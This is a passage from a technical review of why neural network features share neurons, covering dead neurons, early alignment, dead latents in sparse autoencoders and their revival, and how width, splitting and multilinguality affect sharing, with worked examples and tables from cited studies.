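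Other activation functions avoid ReLU's slope of exactly zero for negative totals. The leaky ReLU has a small positive slope there. At a total of −3, the slope is about −0.012 for GELU and −0.088 for SiLU, so the neuron still receives small updates. At −6, SiLU's slope is still about −0.012, but GELU's is practically zero, so a GELU neuron can be almost as stuck as a dead ReLU neuron.

### Neurons that turn in the same few directions

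Active neurons can also be out of reach, because many of them may end up doing the same thing. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, analysed networks with one hidden layer whose weights all start close to zero. The output is then also close to zero, so the error on each input is about as large as its target, y. With N training inputs and squared error, a neuron's incoming weights change at the rate

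dw/dt ≈ (a/N) Σ_k y_k x_k

where the sum covers only the inputs that activate the neuron. Since w is as small as a, this is enough to turn the neuron quickly, but the neuron takes much longer to grow large enough to affect the output. By then, most neurons point in one of a few directions determined by the data. This is early alignment.

In one example, a network is trained on two perpendicular inputs, each with a target of 1. Its neurons have positive outgoing weights, and their incoming weights start in random directions in the same plane as the inputs.

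| Inputs that activate the neuron at the start | Direction it turns towards | Share of these neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Halfway between the two inputs | 1/4 |
| First only | The first input | 1/4 |
| Second only | The second input | 1/4 |
| Neither | None, because it is dead | 1/4 |

A quarter of these neurons respond to both inputs and a quarter are dead, however wide the layer is. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026) proves a similar result for larger sets of perpendicular inputs, where neurons almost immediately stop responding to the inputs that do not contribute to their direction. But few neurons start out dead if the inputs are varied. With 20 perpendicular inputs, a neuron with a random direction has only about a one-in-a-million chance of responding to none of them.

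When inputs are not perpendicular, as in real data, alignment can leave neurons pointing in even fewer directions. In an example from *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023), each of 50 neurons either joined one of two aligned groups or ended up in a dead region.

### 200,000 neurons that act as one

Boursier and Flammarion also give an example in which alignment prevents a network from using capacity that would lower its loss. They trained 200,000 ReLU neurons, each with a bias, on three points:

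| Input | Target | Least-squares line |
|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 1.1 | 0.69 |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

Two neurons can fit these points exactly, for example with ReLU(−4x − 1.9) + ReLU(1.28x + 0.64). But after two million steps, the 200,000 neurons had learned only the least-squares line, the best fit a single neuron can achieve here.

In this example, early alignment can turn neurons toward only one direction, and a neuron pointing that way is active on all three inputs. Once the network reaches the least-squares line, the three errors' contributions to such a neuron's gradient cancel exactly. A neuron with a positive outgoing weight that is active on only some of the inputs could reduce the error, but none is left. Neurons with negative outgoing weights cannot help either, because making them larger would raise the loss. Boursier and Flammarion proved that, for data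 of this kind and small enough starting weights, this failure occurs at every width.

The result depends on the starting weights as well as the data. The proof assumes that each neuron's outgoing weight starts at least as large as its incoming weights. Without that condition, the network can fit data of this kind exactly. However, a similar failure also occurred with a more ordinary random start. A much wider network trained on 40 points generated by an eight-neuron network ended up equivalent to a network with five neurons.

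In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2024) found that leaving capacity unused can be an advantage. With many more training examples than input dimensions, the neurons form a few clusters, so the network behaves like a much narrower one. In their experiments, these clusters mostly persisted throughout training. For one regression problem with d input dimensions and more than about d³ log d examples, they proved that a network of any width learns approximately the least-squares solution. The network does not reach the lowest training loss, but it predicts new data better because it does not fit the noise in the targets.

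Effective width gives the reply a non-circular measure of reachable capacity, because in these networks one can calculate the available directions from the data without first checking which features share neurons. But the theory may not extend to language models, which have many layers and usually start from larger weights. *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a review that covers early alignment, describes the extension to more than two layers as a largely open problem.

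### Dead latents in sparse autoencoders

The same problem occurs on a large scale in SAEs. Their latents are ReLU neurons or similar units, and many can be dead while others respond to mixtures of features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. Both groups counted a latent as dead if it stayed inactive for 10 million tokens.

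| SAE | Total latents | Dead | Living latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, small | 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, medium | 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, large | 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |
| GPT-4, with measures against dead latents | 16 million | 7% | About 15 million |

The medium SAE had about 1.5 million dead latents. There was probably more for them to represent, since the large SAE kept 9 million more latents active on the same layer and reached a lower loss. Gao and colleagues also found that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, which made reconstruction substantially worse. Training an SAE can therefore leave useful capacity idle.

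Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, traced many of these deaths to the starting weights. In some models, a few dimensions have large values that hardly change from one input to the next. If one dimension is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1, a latent with a starting weight of −0.01 on that dimension gets a constant −10 added to its total. The other dimensions can rarely offset this, so the latent is dead before training begins.

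If γ is the size of the average activation vector divided by the size of the variation around it, the share of latents that start with a negative total on all of 100,000 inputs is approximately

Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal value is below z. This is about 0.001% for γ = 1, 20% for γ = 5 and 39% for γ = 15, and it approaches one half. Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the actual share.

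Many SAEs also keep only the k most active latents on each input, so a latent with a positive total still dies if it never ranks among the top k. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, up to 99.2% can die this way. That maximum is reached if the same 64 latents rank highest on every input.

### How to revive dead latents

Dead latents receive no gradient from the ordinary loss, so SAE developers have to supply one or replace the latents' weights. Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which periodically gives dead latents new weights that point towards activations the SAE reconstructs badly.

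Gao and colleagues instead add an auxiliary loss. The SAE first reconstructs an activation x as x′, leaving an error r = x − x′. The dead latents with the highest totals, typically 512 of them, then produce their own reconstruction r′ of that error. The training loss becomes

‖x − x′‖² + α‖r − r′‖²

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) gives 1/32 as the usual value of α and reports that a loss of this kind greatly limited the growth in dead latents during training. Gao and colleagues used this kind of loss and initialized the encoder weights as a copy of the decoder weights, and only 7% of the latents in their largest SAE were dead.

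The auxiliary loss helps latents whose totals are sometimes positive but never reach the top k more than it helps those whose totals are always negative. If a ReLU follows the encoder, a negative total still blocks the gradient. A latent with only negative totals can revive as training changes the bias that the SAE subtracts from every activation before encoding. This bias can gradually learn the constant offset, much as changes in an earlier layer can revive a neuron. But Simon and colleagues found that when γ was high, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million steps.

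Subtracting the average activation before training removes the cause. It reduced the share of latents that were dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero in ESM3, a protein model, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of molecules. Simon and colleagues also found more monosemantic latents after this change in ESM3 and in DINOv3, a vision model. In ESM3, an SAE trained this way recovered more biological concepts than an uncorrected one with four times as many latents.

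This is the best evidence here that some of the mixing in SAEs comes from capacity that training cannot reach. But subtracting the average also changes latents that were alive but active on almost every input, which could make them more monosemantic even if no dead latent revived. A cleaner test would revive the dead latents without changing the activations, then check whether the mixed latents separated.

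### Mixed latents in large dictionaries

Extra living latents will not remove mixing that lowers the SAE's loss, such as the mixing of features that often occur together. The simplest case in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* has three features and only two latents. One option is to store the second and third features and drop the first. The other is to use one latent for the first and second features together, active only when both are present, and the other latent for the third. If both latents can be active at once, the joint latent gives a lower error exactly when

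P(first and second) > P(second without first)

For example, suppose the first two features are each present in 10% of inputs and occur together in 6%. Dropping the first causes an error on 10% of inputs, while the joint latent causes an error only when exactly one of the two is present, which is 4% + 4% = 8%. Which option causes fewer errors depends on how often the features occur together, not on whether they are correlated.

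This SAE has too few latents for its features, and the shortage contributes to the mixing. The paper's detailed proofs cover only such narrow dictionaries, and it credits earlier work with discovering mixing in wide ones. But the limit on active latents has a similar effect at any width, because when two features occur together, a joint latent can represent both with one active latent instead of two.

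The L1 penalty used by Templeton and colleagues also favors joint latents, as a small calculation shows. It multiplies each latent's activation by the length of its decoder direction. Suppose two perpendicular features, x_1 and x_2, are each either 0 or 1. With one latent for each feature, the penalty is 2 when both are present. Now give the SAE three latents:

ReLU(x_1 − x_2), ReLU(x_2 − x_1) and ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 1)

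The first latent is active only when x_1 is present alone, the second only when x_2 is present alone, and the third only when both are present. The third latent's decoder direction is the sum of the two feature directions, with length √2. Reconstruction is still exact, and the penalty when both features are present falls from 2 to about 1.41. Mixing therefore lowers the loss even though this SAE has more latents than features, so a revived latent could add a mixture instead of removing one.

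The calculation depends on a sparsity penalty, which most language models do not have. It explains why an SAE may mix features despite having spare latents, but not why the original model's neurons mix features.

### Resetting inactive neurons

*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that many neurons became dormant during training in networks that learn to act by trial and error. It counts a neuron as dormant if its average activation is below a small fraction of the average for its layer. The paper also introduced a method called ReDo to make these neurons active again.

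At regular intervals, ReDo gives each dormant neuron new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights, a, to zero. This hardly changes the network's output, because the neuron was already contributing little. If the new weights make the neuron active on some inputs, ∂L/∂a is no longer zero on those inputs, so the outgoing weights can start to grow. Once a is no longer zero, the incoming weights can start to change too.

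ReDo greatly reduced the number of dormant neurons and improved the agents' performance, so the networks had capacity that ordinary training wasn't using. In a language model, however, Cetin and colleagues found that reviving nearly a third of the neurons barely changed the loss. Changing the training method made those neurons active, but they added little, at least with the L1 penalty in place.

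Neither result shows whether neurons became less polysemantic. An agent could have fewer dormant neurons and perform better because it learned new features in the revived neurons, while its old features still shared neurons. To find out, researchers would need to measure the same features before and after the reset and compare the result with a network trained for equally long without a reset.

### What the reply gives up

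If the reply is right about a layer, the layer's features share neurons because training can reach too few neurons. This is still a kind of shortage, but the pure capacity explanation describes a layer that has too few neurons in total. In the three-point example, the network had 200,000 neurons when two would have been enough, and different starting weights could have led to an exact fit at the same width, so the number of neurons does not explain the failure.

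A defender who uses this reply has replaced the pure capacity explanation with one in which the starting weights, the data and the training method determine how much of a network is usable. This new explanation could still be right, but it needs evidence both that training cannot reach the dead neurons and that the reachable ones are too few for the features. If a layer of OPT-66B with 11,000 active neurons represented only 5,000 features, unreachable neurons could not explain why any of those features share neurons.

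### Starting from separate neurons

Neurons can also stay idle because using them would not lower the loss, as in the networks Lecomte and colleagues studied. The hidden neurons in these networks have no ReLU, so they cannot die in the way described above.

An experiment could distinguish the two cases by starting training from a solution in which each feature has its own neuron. The researcher would first train a network normally and record its loss. They would then set the weights of a second network with the same architecture to that solution by hand, add a little noise, and train it with the same data, learning rate and penalties.

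| Do the features stay separate? | Final loss compared with normal training | Likely explanation of the sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Lower | Normal training cannot reach the better, separate solution |
| Yes | Equal | Separation brings no benefit |
| Yes | Higher | Sharing is better, but training cannot reach it from this start |
| No | Lower than at the start | Sharing lowers the loss |
| No | Equal to or higher than at the start | Noise or some other effect of training causes sharing |

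The loss in the table must include any penalties, because these also affect the gradient.

Persistence alone settles little, as a result by Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, illustrates. They trained networks with one hidden layer to reproduce a linear function, such as the first coordinate of x. Two neurons can do this exactly, since ReLU(x_1) − ReLU(−x_1) = x_1. Four neurons can also do it with two pairs that point elsewhere:

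u = (1/2, 1/2) and v = (1/2, −1/2)

ReLU(u·x) − ReLU(−u·x) + ReLU(v·x) − ReLU(−v·x) = u·x + v·x = x_1

The error is zero on every input, so gradient descent started at this solution never moves. Yet Tsikouras and colleagues proved that training from small enough starting weights turns every neuron close to the direction of the linear function or its opposite. Both solutions have the same loss, and gradient descent stays at either one once there, but normal training leads to only one of them. Training may likewise never find a separate solution, even if it would stay at that solution once there and even though nothing is wrong with the solution it does find.

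Earlier results suggest that in Lecomte and colleagues' toy networks, the features would stay separate in this test, with the same loss as after normal training. If features occasionally occurred together, starting with them separate could lead to a slightly lower final loss, because the L1 penalty can stop two features that share a neuron from separating during normal training. Normal training would then miss the better solution even though no neuron is dead.

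The networks of Jermyn and colleagues may include both cases. Separation had no benefit on their main task but was associated with a lower loss on absolute values, which suggests that training at low learning rates missed a better solution on the second task. Starting the runs with low learning rates from the separated solution would test this directly.

The paper on the rate-distortion-polysemanticity tradeoff reports a version of the test on an SAE. The SAE had three latents, at most two of which could be active at once, for four features that each appeared in 20% of inputs. The latents started out nearly monosemantic but became mixtures of features during training, and the error fell below the minimum for a monosemantic SAE with the same number of active latents. Sharing therefore lowered the loss, but this SAE had fewer latents than features. Repeating the run with at least four latents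 would test whether the mixing persists without that shortage.

The test is much harder in a language model because nobody knows the model's full set of features, so nobody can write down the solution in which each feature has its own neuron. SAE latents could stand in for the features, but if the latents are themselves mixtures of features, giving each latent its own neuron would mean that features already share neurons at the start of the test.

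## What happens to sharing when networks are made larger

The explanations of sharing predict different results when a layer gets wider and nothing else changes. Suppose a layer must represent n = 256 features.

If features share neurons only because there are too few neurons, sharing ends once the width m reaches 256, the number of features. Below that width, some features must share neurons unless the network drops features. If the network keeps every feature and no neuron holds more than two, at least 256 − m neurons must hold two.

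If features share neurons by chance, as in the networks of Lecomte and colleagues, the expected number of shared neurons is n²/4m, where n is the number of features and m is the number of neurons. Doubling the width halves this number, but it never reaches zero.

Features or tasks may also share representations because sharing helps the network handle new inputs. A network that represents "large" in the same way in English and French can apply what it learns from English text to French. Extra neurons do not remove that advantage, so this kind of sharing should stay level as networks grow, or rise if larger networks are better at finding what two tasks have in common.

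| Neurons (m) | Shared neurons if shortage is the only cause | Shared neurons if chance is the only cause | Sharing that helps with new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | At least 64 | The formula needs m ≥ n | Present |
| 256 | 0 | 64 | Unchanged or higher |
| 512 | 0 | 32 | Unchanged or higher |
| 1,024 | 0 | 16 | Unchanged or higher |
| 4,096 | 0 | 4 | Unchanged or higher |

A real network could combine these curves. For example, a sharp drop near m = 256 followed by a slow decline would suggest that both shortage and chance contribute to sharing. The rate of decline also depends on whether sharing is measured as a number of neurons or as a fraction of the total. Under chance collisions, each doubling of the width halves the number of shared neurons but quarters their fraction of the total, from 25% at m = 256 to 6.25% at m = 512.

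### As many dimensions as classes

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a small artificial classifier to test the prediction about shortage. Each input lists the evidence for n classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. One linear layer compresses the input to m numbers, and another turns these into a score for each class. Every class therefore has a direction in the narrow layer.

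They looked for interference by attacking the network, making small changes to an input to cause a wrong answer. They knew the rule for the correct answer, so they could check that the changes had not altered the correct answer itself.

An example with three classes in two dimensions shows how overlap makes an attack possible:

w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (0, 1), w_3 = (0.71, −0.71)

Suppose the evidence for the three classes is 0.9, 1 and 0. The network scores class 1 at 0.9 and class 2 at 1, so it correctly chooses class 2. If the evidence for class 3 rises to 0.1, class 2 still has the most evidence, but the overlaps change the scores to 0.97 for class 1 and 0.93 for class 2, so the network chooses class 1. If the three directions were perpendicular, evidence for class 3 would not affect the other two scores.

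The most effective way to push an input from class j to class k changes the evidence for class i in proportion to w_i·(w_k − w_j). If the directions w are perpendicular, this change is zero for every class except j and k. Changing the network's answer then requires changing the evidence for those two classes until the correct answer changes too, which no longer counts as an attack.

Stevinson and colleagues found that when m equalled n, training produced perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any strength they tried. They also added classes while keeping the width fixed. The table shows how many inputs the network still classified correctly under attack.

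| Width of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

(The figures for one class per dimension are probably below 100% because this measure also counts mistakes that the network makes without an attack.)

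The capacity explanation passes this test, since the overlap disappears when the shortage does. However, the task favors this explanation because any overlap can cause errors. Evidence for different classes often occurs together, and no activation function removes negative overlaps. In the networks of Lecomte and colleagues, where features never occur together and a ReLU removes negative overlaps, sharing persists at m = n.

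The result also concerns directions and not neurons, because the narrow layer is linear and its directions need not line up with the neurons.

### Overlap that remains in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer before the final scores of image classifiers. With ten classes, the average overlap between class directions (the absolute cosine similarity) fell from 0.61 when the layer had two dimensions to 0.12 when it had ten. Ten dimensions have room for ten perpendicular directions, but training did not produce them.

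The remaining overlap may be harmless. Ten directions spaced as far apart as possible have a cosine similarity of −1/9, or about 0.11 without the sign, which is close to the measured value. Perpendicular directions would give a classifier no advantage over this arrangement, because only the differences between its scores matter. With 100 classes and 100 dimensions, even spacing would give an overlap of only 0.01, but the measured value was 0.06. Some of that overlap may reflect real similarity, since classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, tended to have closer directions.

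Extra dimensions did little to protect these classifiers from attacks. Accuracy under attack was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, while ordinary accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Overlap between class directions therefore can't be the only weakness of an image classifier. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that this overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that every attack depends on it.

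A wider layer also does not reduce sharing if training leaves most of it unused. In a classifier with 384 dimensions and ten classes, stronger weight decay reduced the number of directions that account for 95% of the variation from 29 to 6. As this number fell, the correlation between the attacks and the overlaps between classes rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The width stayed the same, so a plot of sharing against width would not show this effect.

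### More neurons with the same number of weights

Widening a layer normally adds weights as well as neurons, so either could explain a drop in sharing. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) separated the two by splitting each neuron into several while keeping the total number of non-zero weights fixed.

Their main task has on-or-off inputs in groups of four, called clauses. The correct answer is "yes" if all four inputs of at least one clause are on, and each clause counts as one feature. Eight clauses have 32 inputs, so a hidden layer of eight neurons has 256 incoming weights and eight outgoing ones. The split works as follows:

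1. Train the network until its accuracy has almost stopped improving.
2. Replace each neuron with two copies, and give each copy half of the original's inputs. The 16 new neurons have 16 inputs each, so there are still 256 incoming weights.
3. Delete the eight smallest weights to make up for the eight extra outgoing ones.
4. Continue training, and train an unsplit network for equally long as a comparison.

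The split can keep the four inputs of each clause together or divide the inputs at random. In one example with eight clauses and eight original neurons, accuracy was 78.7% without a split, 99.4% with a split by clause and 88.7% with a random split.

Kong and colleagues measured sharing with the capacity formula of Scherlis and colleagues, which gives 1 for a feature with a full dimension to itself. Dividing their totals by the number of clauses gives the average capacity of a clause in networks that started with eight neurons:

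| Clauses | No split | Split by clause | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 32 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

Random splits separated the features almost as well as splits by clause, except with 32 clauses. After a random split, one neuron is unlikely to receive all the inputs of two different clauses. Kong and colleagues estimate that splitting each neuron in two reduces the expected number of such cases by a factor of about 128.

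However, a random split can also break up a clause. With 32 inputs and eight original neurons, there is a 43% chance that no new neuron receives all four inputs of a given clause. This may explain why the random split was less accurate in the example even though it reduced sharing almost as much.

The method also worked on images. Kong and colleagues trained small classifiers on the output of CLIP, an existing vision model, to recognise 100 kinds of object. With eight original neurons, a random split raised accuracy from 57.8% to 65.9%. With 128, the gain was only 0.1 percentage points. Grouping the inputs by estimated features did no better than dividing them at random.

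### Which resource was scarce

In these experiments, the number of neurons limited the networks more than the number of weights did. Accuracy rose and sharing fell when the networks had more neurons but the same number of non-zero weights. This agrees with the pruning experiment of Frankle and Bau, who removed most of a network's weights without making its units less interpretable.

The unsplit networks often had enough neurons to give each clause its own. One neuron can detect a clause with four equal weights and a negative bias. In the data, an "on" input is between 3 and 3.5 and an "off" input is between 0 and 0.5. The inputs of a complete clause therefore add up to at least 12, and those of an incomplete one to at most 11, so a bias of −11.5 separates the two. Eight neurons are thus enough for eight clauses. Yet even with only three clauses, the average capacity in the unsplit networks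 was 0.63.

Splitting also improved accuracy in networks with plenty of neurons. In a version with an extra trainable layer before the neurons, a random split raised the accuracy of a network with 32 neurons for eight clauses from 91.6% to 94.4%. The unsplit network had more than enough neurons for a perfect solution, but training did not find one. Accuracy was therefore limited by how many neurons training could use effectively. Splitting probably helped by restricting which inputs each neuron could combine.

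A control experiment supports this. Kong and colleagues kept the numbers of neurons and non-zero weights the same but chose each new neuron's inputs independently, so two copies of a neuron could receive the same input. These networks generally did worse than those with separate inputs, and with many copies per neuron they did worse than the unsplit networks, so adding neurons was not enough by itself to improve accuracy. However, the control is imperfect because when two copies each receive a random half of the inputs, about a quarter of the original neuron's inputs reach neither copy, and this loss could also reduce accuracy.

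### Two languages in small and large models

Sharing between languages differs from sharing between unrelated features, because a neuron that responds to "large" and its French translation may represent a single concept, while one that responds to cats and cars represents two. The capacity explanation can still apply, because a network with enough room could learn each language separately.

Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, tested this with English and an artificial copy of it. The copy has the same grammar and meanings, but each token has a different number from its English counterpart, so the numbers give no information about which words correspond. They trained a small BERT, with 64 dimensions and 256 neurons in each MLP, and one of the standard size, with 768 dimensions and 3,072 neurons. The training text was a simplified New Testament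 of 228,000 words in each language.

To measure sharing, the researchers tested how often the activations for a word or sentence in one language were closest to those for its translation. A score of 1 means this always happened. They also removed three links between the languages: the shared codes for word positions, the shared special tokens, and a training step that replaces some words with random ones from either language.

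| Training setup | Small BERT | Large BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Separate position codes | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| All three links removed | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The smaller model shared more in every case. Dufter and Schütze suggest that a model with few parameters must use them efficiently, and so represents the languages' common structure only once. But limited capacity cannot explain all the sharing, since the large model still scored 0.58 with the standard setup. It scored lower than the small model because it was worse at matching words, though it matched sentences at least as well.

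Dufter and Schütze's models differed in learning rate as well as size, with a rate of 0.002 for the small model and 0.0001 for the large one. Jermyn and colleagues found that the learning rate alone can determine how much sharing a network has, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

### More sharing in a larger Claude model

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports the opposite trend. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The researchers gave the models paragraphs in English, French and Chinese, compared the features active on each translation, and divided the number active in both languages by the number active in either. Sharing was greatest in the middle layers, and the increase with model size was especially clear for languages with different scripts.

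Both results can be true because the models had very different amounts of text to learn from. The large BERT had about 85 million parameters outside its vocabulary, or nearly 200 for every word of training text, so it could memorise much of the text in each language separately. Its perplexity was lower than the small model's on the training text (2 compared with 9) but higher on other text (261 compared with 217). A commercial language model learns from far more text than it could memorise, so representing a concept once for all languages saves room and lets the model use in one language what it has learned in another.

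Dufter and Schütze anticipated this difference. They point out that a model with too many parameters for the 104 Wikipedias used to train multilingual BERT would be hard to build in practice. Sharing might therefore first rise with size, as models become able to learn more abstract concepts, and then fall once a model has room to memorise each language separately. None of the studies discussed here covers a wide enough range of sizes to test this.

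Dufter and Schütze measured sharing by comparing whole activation vectors, while Anthropic counted shared features estimated by a second network, which captures only part of what the model computes. The proportion of shared features could rise because the larger model has more of them or because the second network captures them better.

### Later evidence on languages

*ATLAS* (2025) measured how much training on one language helps or harms another. In larger models, pairs of languages that help each other did so slightly more, while the harm between pairs that interfere in small models fell sharply, approaching zero. A capacity explanation predicts the drop in harm, since languages compete less when there is more room. But help increased even as room became less scarce, which suggests that languages share for another reason as well. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) similarly found that larger models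 are better at using knowledge learned in one language to answer questions in another, although further increases in size help less. Both papers measure performance, so they provide only indirect evidence about shared neurons or features.

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied how five families of language models choose verb endings that match the subject, as in "she runs". In a sentence with the wrong subject, they replaced the output of one attention head (a part of a transformer that moves information between tokens) with its output for the right subject. They then measured how far this restored the right ending. Repeating this for every head shows which heads a model uses for the task in each language.

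Models relied on similar attention heads across languages whose verbs change with the subject. The heads used for languages without such endings, like Chinese, were less similar. English verbs change only for "he", "she" and "it" in the present tense, and English was closer to the first group in exactly those cases. Overlap that arose by chance would not follow grammar in this way, so the sharing probably reflects a common computation. The similarity varied between model families, but the families differ in more than size, so this does not show whether larger models share more.

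Training data can change how much a network shares representations, even when its size stays the same. *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) describes models trained on two copies of English with different tokens. The copies had more similar representations when one made up most of the training text than when both were equally common.

Sharing also changes during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that early in training, the multilingual language model BLOOM had separate features for the same grammatical role in different languages, and that these later merged. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) describes a similar shift from neurons for one language to neurons shared by several, and attributes it to limited capacity.

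A model's width stays the same throughout training, so a change in width cannot cause the merging. Capacity could still be the cause if the model starts with enough room and then runs short as it learns more. Smaller models should then merge languages sooner. Dufter and Schütze did find that sharing rose earlier in their small model, but its higher learning rate could also have caused this.

### Individual units in larger vision models

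If wider layers gave features their own neurons, people should find individual neurons easier to understand in larger models. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They showed participants images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly. Participants then judged which of two new images would activate the unit more. Units were no easier to interpret in larger models or in models trained on more data.

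In a follow-up, *Measuring Per-unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with an automatic measure and applied it to 835 vision models. Units tended to be less interpretable in models that classified images more accurately. Casper and colleagues, using a rougher measure, had also found no consistent advantage for wide networks.

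These results fit poorly with the idea that extra width alone gives each neuron a single meaning. They do not show that a shortage of capacity has no effect on sharing, because a unit can be hard to interpret without being shared. A more accurate model may use subtle properties of images that people do not recognise, and a unit that detected only one of these would still be hard to interpret. Features may also lie along directions that are rotated relative to the neurons, which Shi and colleagues note as another source of polysemantic neurons, and extra width need not remove this rotation.

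The neuron-splitting method of Kong and colleagues could help distinguish these possibilities, because it reduces overlap without changing the task or the number of non-zero weights. If people found the units easier to interpret after a split, shared neurons would be part of the reason units are hard to understand.

### What else changes with size

The three predicted curves assume the number of features stays at 256, but larger models probably represent more features. Stevinson and colleagues point out that larger language models need SAEs with more latents, which suggests that the number of features grows with the model. Bereska and colleagues also found that adversarial training increased the number of features in wide image classifiers and reduced it in narrow ones.

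If the number of features grows as fast as the width, the curves no longer distinguish the explanations, because a shortage of neurons, chance and the benefits of sharing could each produce a level curve. With 512 features and 512 neurons, the chance formula gives 128 shared neurons, the same 25% of the layer as with 256 of each. If a model always has twice as many features as neurons, it is equally short of neurons at every size, so a shortage would also keep the shared fraction constant.

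Kong and colleagues showed how much this can matter by varying the number of neurons and the number of object classes, a rough proxy for the number of features. The table gives the accuracy before and after a random split.

| Neurons before the split | Classes | No split | Random split | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 76.9% | 77.7% | 0.8 |
| 25 | 40 | 82.4% | 82.5% | 0.1 |
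| 25 | 100 | 75.3% | 76.2% | 0.9 |

With 40 classes, the benefit of splitting almost disappeared as the layer grew, but it remained when the number of classes grew in proportion to the number of neurons. Someone who saw only the first and last rows might conclude that width has no effect on interference.

Larger models also usually train on more data. From the extra data, a model can learn rare features that it would not learn from a smaller dataset, which leaves fewer neurons per feature. Longer training can also give the model more time to merge features from different languages, as in BLOOM. A large model might therefore share more between languages than a small one even if its size had no effect.

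An experiment with two copies of English could avoid most of these problems. Researchers would train models of several widths on the same text, using too much text for any model to memorise and a suitable learning rate for each width. They would measure sharing between a word and its translation separately from sharing between unrelated concepts, because a single average over all features could hide changes in either. If a shortage of capacity causes only the second kind of sharing, unrelated concepts should separate as the models widen while translations stay together.
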